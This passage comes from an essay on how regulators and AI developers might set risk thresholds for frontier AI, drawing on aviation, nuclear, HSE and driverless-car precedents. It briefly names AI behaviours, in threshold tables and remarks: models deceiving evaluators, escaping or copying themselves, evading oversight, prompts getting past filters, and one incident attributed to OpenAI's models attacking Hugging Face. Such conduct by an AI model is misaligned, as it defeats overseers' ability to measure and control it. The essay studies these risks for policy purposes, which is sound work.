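| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must become safer or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more |

HSE took these figures, too, from risks people already faced. One in 1,000 was about the risk of dying in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and one in 10,000 was close to the risk of dying on the roads. The limit for the public is stricter because bystanders did not choose the risk and are not paid for it. HSE added a separate guideline for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

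Most industrial risks fall in the middle region, where the rule is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, an English court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a safety measure costs £2 million and would on average prevent one death, a benefit the government values at £1 million. The measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator may well have to pay for it, because a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate. HSE has not fixed the point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so operators and inspectors argue each case separately. Behrens and Özcan note that British nuclear operators do this in safety cases, documents that set out a plant's hazards and justify why reducing them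 further would cost too much.

### Inferring what people accept, or asking them

The American and British figures, like Concorde's, rest on the idea that people accept the risks they already live with. The engineer Chauncey Starr turned this idea into a method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies through trial and error, so researchers could infer that balance from historical data. He estimated deaths per person per hour of exposure for activities such as car travel, flying, hunting and electricity use. He then compared this risk with the benefit, which he measured by what participants spent on the activity or what it added to their income.

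Starr found that people accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that brought the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They seemed to judge risks against the death rate from disease. Starr later worked for the electricity industry's research institute and applied similar reasoning to reactors. According to the NRC history, in 1981 he proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year, a level he thought people normally accepted in daily life. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone runs from natural hazards.

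The main objection to Starr's method is that people put up with many risks they have not accepted. A miner may have no other job to go to, and smokers in the 1930s did not know what cigarettes would do to them, but the method counts their behavior as evidence of consent. It also treats the balance that past politics and markets struck as the right one for the future.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues directly asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Participants judged either how risky or how beneficial each was, and how much safer it would have to become to be acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people took them voluntarily and whether they were new.

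The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already struck an acceptable balance. They saw little systematic relation between an activity's current risk and its benefits, but they considered higher levels of risk acceptable for more beneficial activities. The nine characteristics largely reduced to two, roughly how unfamiliar a risk was and how much people dreaded it, and these helped to predict how much risk participants would accept in exchange for a benefit.

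A sample of seventy-six members of a civic group does not represent the public, and respondents could ask for more safety without giving anything up. Their answers are also hard to turn into a limit. Someone who believes that a technology kills 10,000 people a year and wants it to be ten times safer has in effect accepted 1,000 deaths a year. If the true figure is 10, the regulator can't tell whether that person wants one death a year or would accept 1,000.

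Surveys give a hint of what limit people would want for frontier AI. They would probably demand a stricter limit than they do for cars, because an AI catastrophe would be unfamiliar and dreadful, and most of its victims would not have chosen the risk. Starr's method is even less informative. Widespread use of chatbots shows that people accept chatbots' ordinary faults, but not that they accept a chance of an engineered pandemic, which they would face even if they stopped using chatbots.

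### What does not carry over to AI

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the best-known AI developers, doubts whether limits like aviation's would work for AI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that aviation regulators had empirical data and understood how aircraft fail, while AI has no comparable history and may fail in unprecedented ways. The developers have an interest in this conclusion, since a risk threshold could stop a release. But documents from aviation and nuclear regulators support it, and in some respects go further.

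Concorde's regulators could start from a rate of one severe accident per million flight hours. AI has had incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, but no catastrophe from which to calculate a similar starting rate.

Even within aviation, the one-in-a-billion limit does not cover the kinds of failure that matter most in AI. The JAA wrote that its method was not directly applicable to software, because nobody can assess the number or kind of errors that remain after testing. It left software to separate standards for how programmers develop and check it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. Aviation and nuclear regulators also left out deliberate attacks. The JAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage, and the NRC kept sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring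 the risk. A frontier model is software that interacts constantly with people, some of whom are trying to misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways others could misuse their systems.

AI also lacks a natural unit of exposure. A flight hour is much the same thing for any airliner, and a reactor-year is much the same for any reactor. An hour of work by an AI agent could mean one copy answering emails or thousands of copies looking for flaws in software. Counting conversations would be easy but misleading. If a regulator allowed one catastrophe per billion conversations, a service that handled a billion conversations a day could average one catastrophe a day and still comply.

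The AI system being tested also keeps changing. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos within half a year, and customers keep connecting them to new tools. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it has to work out how the change affects the original safety assessment.

The size of the possible harm may be the hardest difference to deal with. An air crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground. Radiation from a reactor accident is worst near the plant, which is why the NRC could write its goals for people within a mile or 10 miles. The risk from AI isn't concentrated around a site in this way. If a regulator extended the nuclear limit of one in 2 million a year to everyone on Earth, about 4,000 scattered deaths a year would meet it. So would a one-in-2-million annual chance of killing all 8 billion people. The risk to each individual is the same in both cases,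 but few people would regard them as equally bad.

In 1980 the advisory committee on reactor safety at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed giving more weight to early deaths in large accidents by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2. Under that formula, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as much as almost 4,000 accidents that each killed one person. The NRC's final safety goals contain no such weighting, and they cover only deaths, leaving out contaminated land and other economic damage. An AI threshold modelled on these goals would miss harms that may not kill anyone, such as the loss of political control.

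Rules that don't depend on an accident rate transfer better to AI. A developer can apply ALARP to a single safeguard without knowing the total risk. If a filter costs little and blocks many requests for help with weapons, leaving it out is hard to justify whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. But ALARP needs the upper limit on risk that HSE gave it. Without that limit, a developer could justify releasing an extremely dangerous model by arguing that making it safer would be too expensive.

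The rule against single failures is also useful. For AI, it would mean that the failure of one safeguard, such as a filter that a clever prompt gets past, should never be enough to cause a catastrophe. Aviation engineers know that backups help much less if they share a weakness, and the FAA asks for specific studies of whether failures are independent. A model monitored by a second copy of itself would need the same scrutiny. Where AI regulators cannot define realistic scenarios, they could follow the FAA, which in such cases, including emergency evacuations, dropped the probability requirement and instead required particular design features or proof of reliability.

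### Did other industries set goals before they could measure?

Supporters of risk thresholds can reply that no industry had good measurements at the start, and that people can die while an industry waits for them. Behrens and Özcan observe that several dangerous industries got risk thresholds surprisingly late, often only after an accident had harmed the public. The United States, for example, passed its safety law for federal dams in 1978, after several major dams had failed. Behrens and Özcan would rather see thresholds for AI set before a disaster happens.

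The NRC's account of nuclear regulation supports part of this reply, because experts proposed numerical limits before anyone could check a plant against them. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a limit that related the frequency of reactor accidents to the amount of radioactive iodine they released. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A method for estimating such frequencies arrived only in October 1975, with a large government study of reactor safety.

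But the regulator did not adopt any of these early numbers as official goals. It approved a trial version in 1983, eight years after the method appeared, and kept it out of licensing for the two years of the trial. During that time, staff compared some past decisions with the goals and found that they generally agreed, although this depended on how staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. After the final version came out in 1986, the regulator used the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. In 1990 the Commission still considered the estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Behrens and Özcan are therefore wrong to present the one-in-10,000 limit on core damage as one that American operators must show they meet.

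The caution was reasonable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, gives the example of two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but after recalculation the ratio fell to two. If a limit had fallen between the two plants' estimates, one plant could have passed and the other failed because of an error in the arithmetic. These analysts were studying pumps, valves and backup generators, whose failures engineers can count, and nobody has similar data on the parts of a language model.

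The nuclear precedent supports a provisional risk threshold for AI that regulators test on past release decisions but do not use to make new ones. It gives much less support to a threshold that a model must meet next year. American regulators could wait partly because they already had binding rules that did not depend on the risk estimates. They required conservative designs and strong containment buildings, favoured sites away from cities, and could refuse a licence to a plant that did not comply.

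## Deriving a threshold from the harm that can be tolerated

If no other industry's limit fits AI, a regulator or developer can try to calculate one. It decides how much harm to tolerate, works out how an AI system could cause that harm, and calculates the level of capability at which the harm would exceed the tolerated amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) advises companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

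### From $50 million to a test score

In an invented example, criminals phone a company's finance department, pose as one of its executives and ask for an urgent transfer. An AI model could help them by writing the script or imitating the executive's voice. Calculating a threshold for this case takes five steps.

1. *State the tolerance.* Society will tolerate at most $50 million a year in extra losses from this kind of fraud.
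2. *Model the path to harm.* Criminals make attempts, some attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim money. The extra loss is the number of attempts × the rise in the success rate × the loss per success.
3. *Estimate the parameters.* Criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, and each success costs $1 million.
4. *Solve for the permitted change.* A loss of $50 million means 50 extra successes. Out of 2,000 attempts that is 2.5%, so AI may raise the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, for example from 4% to 6.5%.
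5. *Choose a test result that stands for it.* Suppose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, scores models from 0 to 100 on simulated frauds. Experts estimate that every 20 points on it add one percentage point to the real success rate. The capability threshold is then a score of 50.

The last step avoids measuring the success rate itself, which would take a lot of work. Researchers would need roughly 1,200 simulated calls with AI and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6.5%. They would need about 25,000 of each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 4.5%.

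The arithmetic is easy, but the answer is only as good as the estimates. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 50 extra successes are only 0.5% of the total, and the permitted rise falls to 0.5 points. Other changes matter about as much:

| What changes | Permitted rise in success rate | Threshold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.5 points | 50 |
| 10,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000 | 0.5 points | 10 |
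| A loss of $2 million per success instead of $1 million | 1.25 points | 25 |
| A tolerance of $100 million instead of $50 million | 5 points | 100 |
| 10 test points per percentage point instead of 20 | 2.5 points | 25 |

A threshold of 100 would be nearly useless, since only a model with a perfect score could reach it.

These errors multiply. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 and the loss per success anywhere from $500,000 to $2 million, the permitted rise is between 0.25 and 10 points. This fortyfold range does not include uncertainty about the benchmark itself.

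Somebody also has to decide which part of the range to use. Suppose 2,000 and 10,000 attempts are equally likely. A permitted rise of 2.5 points would then lead to a loss of either $50 million or $250 million. The average is $150 million, three times the tolerance. The rise would have to be limited to about 0.83 points to keep the average loss at $50 million, or to 0.5 points to keep the loss within $50 million in both cases. More data on fraud might narrow the range, but it can't show whether society meant the $50 million as an average or as a ceiling.

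The assumed path to harm may also be wrong. The calculation above assumes that criminals make the same number of attempts with or without AI, but an obvious use of AI is to make more calls. With 2,000 attempts and a success rate of 4%, the fraud costs $80 million a year. If AI lets criminals make 10,000 attempts with the same success rate, losses rise to $400 million. The extra $320 million is more than six times the tolerance. A test of how persuasive the model is would not detect this increase.

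### What the tolerance covers

The $50 million figure means little until someone decides what counts towards it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios make up a smaller share of the total risk. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A regulator that allowed $50 million for each of ten kinds of fraud, or for each of ten developers, would be tolerating $500 million in total.

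The period over which harm is counted also matters. Twelve months would suit companies' yearly planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so its harm would fall outside that period. The rules also have to define which effects count. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers displaced by AI. Where AI adds to an existing risk, they would usually limit the increase, stating the limit in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

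Most regulators seem to have set the amount of harm they tolerate by reviewing and copying limits from other industries or countries. This has produced some agreement on the risk to one individual, where a limit of one death in a million per year is common, but much less on disasters. For the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of one in a million for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit 100,000 times lower, at one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels.

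The main alternative is to weigh costs against benefits, which few regulators have done systematically. Maritime regulators borrowed a figure from aviation for how much benefit outweighs the risk of one death, and measured the benefit by company revenue. A scientific advance that AI makes possible may bring the AI's developer little revenue, so this method could set the risk limit for AI too low. Putting a price on harms such as discrimination or disinformation is harder still.

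### Why decide by capability?

Risk thresholds have advantages over capability thresholds. They concern the harm itself, and a company can use them to measure the dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so that it doesn't spend heavily on the smaller one.

But a company can only use a risk threshold if it can estimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates highly unreliable for frontier AI. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, without asking any of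 them to estimate the total risk.

They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

One objection is that a capability threshold derived from an unreliable risk estimate is no more reliable than the estimate. In the fraud example, evaluators can measure fairly precisely whether a system scores 50, but setting the threshold at 50 depends on a guess about how many calls criminals make.

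This is true, but the arrangement has practical merits. The company makes the guess once, well before release, when outsiders can still dispute it. Two evaluators who disagree about fraud can also agree on whether a model scored above 50. The proposal is weaker in that it would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lenient, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company that wants to sell its product will often find such a reason, so it should at least publish the estimate it set aside.

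### Risk models built since 2024

In 2024 the calculation was mostly a proposal. The nearest thing to a working version comes from the research organisation SaferAI, where Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has four factors:

- the number of attackers
- the attempts each attacker makes in a year
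- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

Together these factors give the expected damage per year. The researchers first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. To estimate the probability of success, they split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then had human or simulated experts estimate how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that performed at a given level on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage. Someone who has decided how much damage to tolerate could use such a model in reverse to find the corresponding benchmark performance.

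In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without it. All four factors contributed to the increase across the scenarios, and none stood out as the main one. The problem with the fraud calculation is therefore general, and a threshold based only on how skilled an attack is will miss part of the harm.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the scenarios in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Both findings are a problem for anyone deriving a threshold, because changing one quantity in the fraud example, the number of attempts, moved the threshold from 50 to 10, and a threshold for future models has to be set where the tasks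 are hardest.

The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, because recruiting people for every scenario is slow. The simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the human ones and were less uncertain about it, and the gap between the two estimates grew as the tasks got harder. A developer that relied on simulated experts would therefore set a more lenient threshold and be more confident in it.

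Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They argue for publishing them because experts who see a specific number can find out exactly where they disagree, which is hard with a word like "low". The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is meant to extend the approach to weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but most of the testing so far has been on cyberattacks. They were a sensible place to start because there are records of past attacks. Loss of control has hardly any history from which to estimate a baseline, so the numbers would rest almost entirely on opinion.

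A white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, deals with how to keep such a model up to date. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that lead to it. Murray and colleagues use them too. To see how one works, suppose that a fraudulent call succeeds 8% of the time if the AI's script is as good as an expert's and 4% of the time otherwise. If the probability of an expert-level script is 0.3, the overall success rate is

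0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.2%

which is a rise of 1.2 points over the rate without AI. If testers later find that the scripts have improved, and the probability goes up to 0.7, the success rate becomes 6.8%. The rise is now 2.8 points, which is over the permitted 2.5.

A network like this can combine test results, crime statistics and expert opinion, and shows which variable would do most to push the risk over the limit. Where data are scarce, the network can treat an expert's estimate as a small imaginary dataset, which is larger the more confident the expert is. Real data gradually outweigh it as they accumulate. Weighting experts by confidence could mislead in practice, because Murray and colleagues found that experts differ greatly in how confident they are about their own uncertainty, and the most confident expert is not necessarily the best informed.

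Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, fraud by deceptive messages, but don't propose a threshold. They admit that nobody has a dataset of intolerable outcomes against which to check a network, so they suggest indirect checks, such as whether the network matches known patterns of attack and whether it would have predicted incidents that happened later. They also warn that industry reports, an important source of data, may exaggerate a threat to increase demand for security products. They write that even with a precise network, deciding what is intolerable would remain a "societal, not statistical, challenge".

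### A margin in place of a calculation

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same Berkeley center, handled missing estimates differently. It proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk without first calculating how likely each harm was.

| Risk | A model crosses the threshold if, for example, it |
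| --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful for malicious weapons work than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals |
| Cyber operations | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or brings new targets within reach |
| Autonomy | can copy itself or escape, or substantially accelerates AI research |
| Persuasion and manipulation | helps fraudsters do better than existing techniques at obtaining sensitive information or cloning identities |
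| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Toxicity | complies with requests for illegal toxic content |
| Discrimination | fails industry standards for fairness and causes a substantial disparity in outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace so many jobs, without adequate remedies, that large groups fall into poverty with no means to subsist |

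For each risk, they gave reasons why it could be intolerable and evidence that models were already moving towards it. Several of the thresholds follow existing company policies. For weapons, for example, the comparison with the internet and manuals was already common.

They chose where to draw the line mostly out of caution. They wanted "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, and recommended a large margin. If human expertise is the danger level, a developer might set its threshold halfway to that level, especially for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download. In general they would put the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe". A substantial increase must be more than detectable, since otherwise developers would have a reason not to look for small effects. They would also set some thresholds without giving credit for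 safeguards, because users can often get round these or train them away.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the risk might be tolerable if novices could learn about weapons from a model but had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Because they lack reliable estimates of that chance, they set the threshold as if the risk were intolerable. Koessler and colleagues had criticised companies for a similar approach, arguing that thresholds can be too restrictive when they consider only whether a harm is possible and not how likely it is. Caution seems right for weapons that could kill millions, but it is harder to defend for fraud, where the losses are limited and a regulator can tighten the rule after a bad year.

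These proposals are also further from finished thresholds than they appear in the table. Raman and colleagues leave the tolerated amounts for others to set, using placeholders such as "x%" and "y%" in their examples of more precise wording. The threshold for socioeconomic disruption is hard to use before release because whether people fall into poverty depends on how employers and governments respond.

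### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published

Like Anthropic's thresholds, those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly describe a capability in words and give no figure for tolerated harm. OpenAI defines two levels in general terms. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the full Critical definition, and Jackson and colleagues reproduce the High one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the current wording of the company's main thresholds, called "critical capability levels". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, April 2026) starts from catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them.

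| Company | Threshold | Wording, shortened and partly paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | Removes what now limits the scale of cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on fairly well-protected targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Can find and develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal |
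| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources in reference scenarios, with the same result |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, acceleration | Has sped up AI development so that progress is substantially faster than at historical rates |
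| Google DeepMind | AI research, automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control | Would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome |

A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI also has a High threshold for AI self-improvement. As AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it, a model reaches this level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulation and lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for models that could evade oversight.

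None of the three companies appears to have published a calculation that derives its thresholds from a tolerated amount of harm. Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Meta works in a similar order, from outcome to scenario to capability. Both have done the second step of the fraud example, but they can't do the fourth without a stated tolerance and estimated parameters. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model to a risk level.

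A few other developers use numerical criteria. Jackson and colleagues report that the company Magic would consider a model critical if, among other things, it cut the cost of finding new zero-day flaws at least tenfold for an expert attacker. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But Magic's criterion is not tied to a tolerated loss, and xAI's definition specifies how severe an event must be without setting an acceptable probability.

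OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a threshold expressed in words can still trigger action. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold. The company did not have to calculate expected losses before acting, and waiting for a calculation could have delayed its response. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was by then rewriting the document that contains its thresholds.

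It is harder to decide in words when the safeguards are sufficient. Murray and colleagues object that a company which measures capability but not risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or show that the reduction is enough. Google DeepMind, for example, will release a model that reaches a critical level for misuse once it judges that safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". It lists what it will consider, including how well the safeguards work and how widely it will release the model, but its rule gives no figure for acceptable risk.

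Companies have some good reasons not to publish a full derivation. A detailed path to a biological weapon could help somebody build one, and numbers as uncertain as these could give false confidence. Neither reason prevents a company from publishing the amount of harm it is willing to tolerate.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Using the Code is voluntary, as the chairs who led its drafting explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk, determining whether their model meets them, and using the result to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using it.

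The criteria are risk tiers. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on what the model can do, and fixed in advance. The developer chooses how much risk is acceptable but can't change this just before a release. It is supposed to go ahead only when every systemic risk, meaning every large-scale risk the Code covers, is at an acceptable level. The Code thus has developers set criteria before they see results, as established risk management does, but it doesn't require them all to accept the same amount of harm. In the fraud example, a developer that tolerates $50 million would put its tier at a score of 50, and one that tolerates $100 million would put it at 100. Both tiers would meet the three requirements.

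The Code also requires a safety margin, a gap between the threshold and the highest result allowed to pass. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, developers must quantify this margin, accounting for earlier gaps in their evaluations and the chance that somebody gets around the safeguards. Suppose a developer's tests have underestimated earlier models by up to 10 points. With a threshold of 50 and a margin of 10, a new model would have to score below 40. This margin covers the error in the test but not the uncertainty about how many calls criminals make, which could by itself lower the threshold to 10.

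Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Its officials could fairly easily determine whether a company had kept to its own tiers. To show that the tiers were too lenient, the officials would need their own view of how much harm is acceptable, and the Code leaves that choice to the developer.

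## Comparing with people, earlier models and rival models

An evaluator who can neither borrow a limit nor calculate one can still compare the new system with something that already exists. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can decide the verdict. In the invented fraud example, suppose that calls made with a new model succeed 7% of the time:

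| Baseline | Success rate | The new model's difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals without AI | 4% | 3 points higher |
| Average of a panel of reference models | 5% | 2 points higher |
| The developer's previous model | 6.5% | 0.5 points higher |
| The leading rival's model | 7.5% | 0.5 points lower |
| A skilled human fraudster | 10% | 3 points lower |

The model raises risk by more than the permitted 2.5 points compared with a world without AI. Its developer could also truthfully say that it is hardly riskier than the last version and safer than the leading rival.

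### At least as good as what it replaces

Some regulators require new systems to be compared with existing ones. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a new system must not bring more risk than the existing state of the art. "Globally" means that the comparison is between total risks. Suppose an old metro line has four deaths a year from collisions and two at its doors. An automatic line with one death a year from collisions and three at its doors would pass, because its total is four rather than six, even though its doors are more dangerous.

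The rule assumes that the public already accepts the present system, so the regulator doesn't have to say how many deaths are acceptable. It works only if there is a present system that does the same job as the new one. An existing metro line can serve as the standard for a new one, but a general-purpose model has no obvious predecessor, because it takes over bits of work from search engines, junior programmers and many others. The rule suits driverless cars much better, since they do what human drivers do on the same roads.

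### Driverless cars and human drivers

The best data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The latest peer-reviewed comparison on the company's own list, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper by Kusano's team, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to police than the human benchmark.

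Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone.

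To calculate a human crash rate to compare with Waymo's, the researchers took mileage and police-reported crashes from state records for the areas where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They then weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes.

They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the public's crashes would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Finally, they raised the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

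A company that evaluates its own cars has an interest in each of these choices, but outsiders have reached a similar answer using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human crash count unadjusted and reduced the automated one. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and removed the 78% that they judged a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. Waymo's vehicles had 64 remaining crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

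The total is fairly certain, but some of its parts are not. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. They could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or several times as dangerous, and a rule like GAMAB would have passed them either way. Waymo's larger dataset now shows 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists. The cars had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate they would have had only about 1.1, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

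A rate per mile also leaves out how many miles people travel. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benefit could shrink or reverse if driverless taxis add traffic. If the taxis crash at about a third of the human rate, tripling the miles would cancel the benefit. The result doesn't carry over to other companies either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the humans, and its competitor Cruise had significantly more.

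### Average drivers and careful ones

Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo takes the same view of its own figures. It says they show an improvement on the status quo, and that it uses a safety case to decide, before release, whether a car is safe enough.

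Britain chose a stricter baseline than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The difference could be large. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, and impaired or careless driving accounts for 10% of the miles and half of the crashes. Careful drivers then have 2 crashes in every 900,000 miles, or about 2.2 per million. A car with 3 crashes per million miles would crash 25% less often than the average driver but about a third more often than a careful one.

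Those numbers are invented because nobody has the real ones. States record crashes involving drunk drivers, but not how many miles people drive drunk or while looking at their phones. Waymo therefore studies how well its cars avoid collisions by comparing them with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company had already dismissed a comparison with drivers at their worst as too easy. Most people would probably want a careful driver as the baseline, but that is harder to measure than the average driver. The average driver is good enough for finding out whether the roads are getting safer, but deciding whether a particular crash was excusable requires a comparison with a careful driver.

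A self-driving car that drives as well as a person meets a minimum standard, but a language model that knows as much virology as an expert may have reached a dangerous level. A model somewhat below the expert isn't necessarily harmless, because its users can run thousands of copies at once. Copies also share their faults, so a bad software update can affect a whole fleet of cars at the same time, while a drunk driver endangers the people near one car.

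### A world without AI
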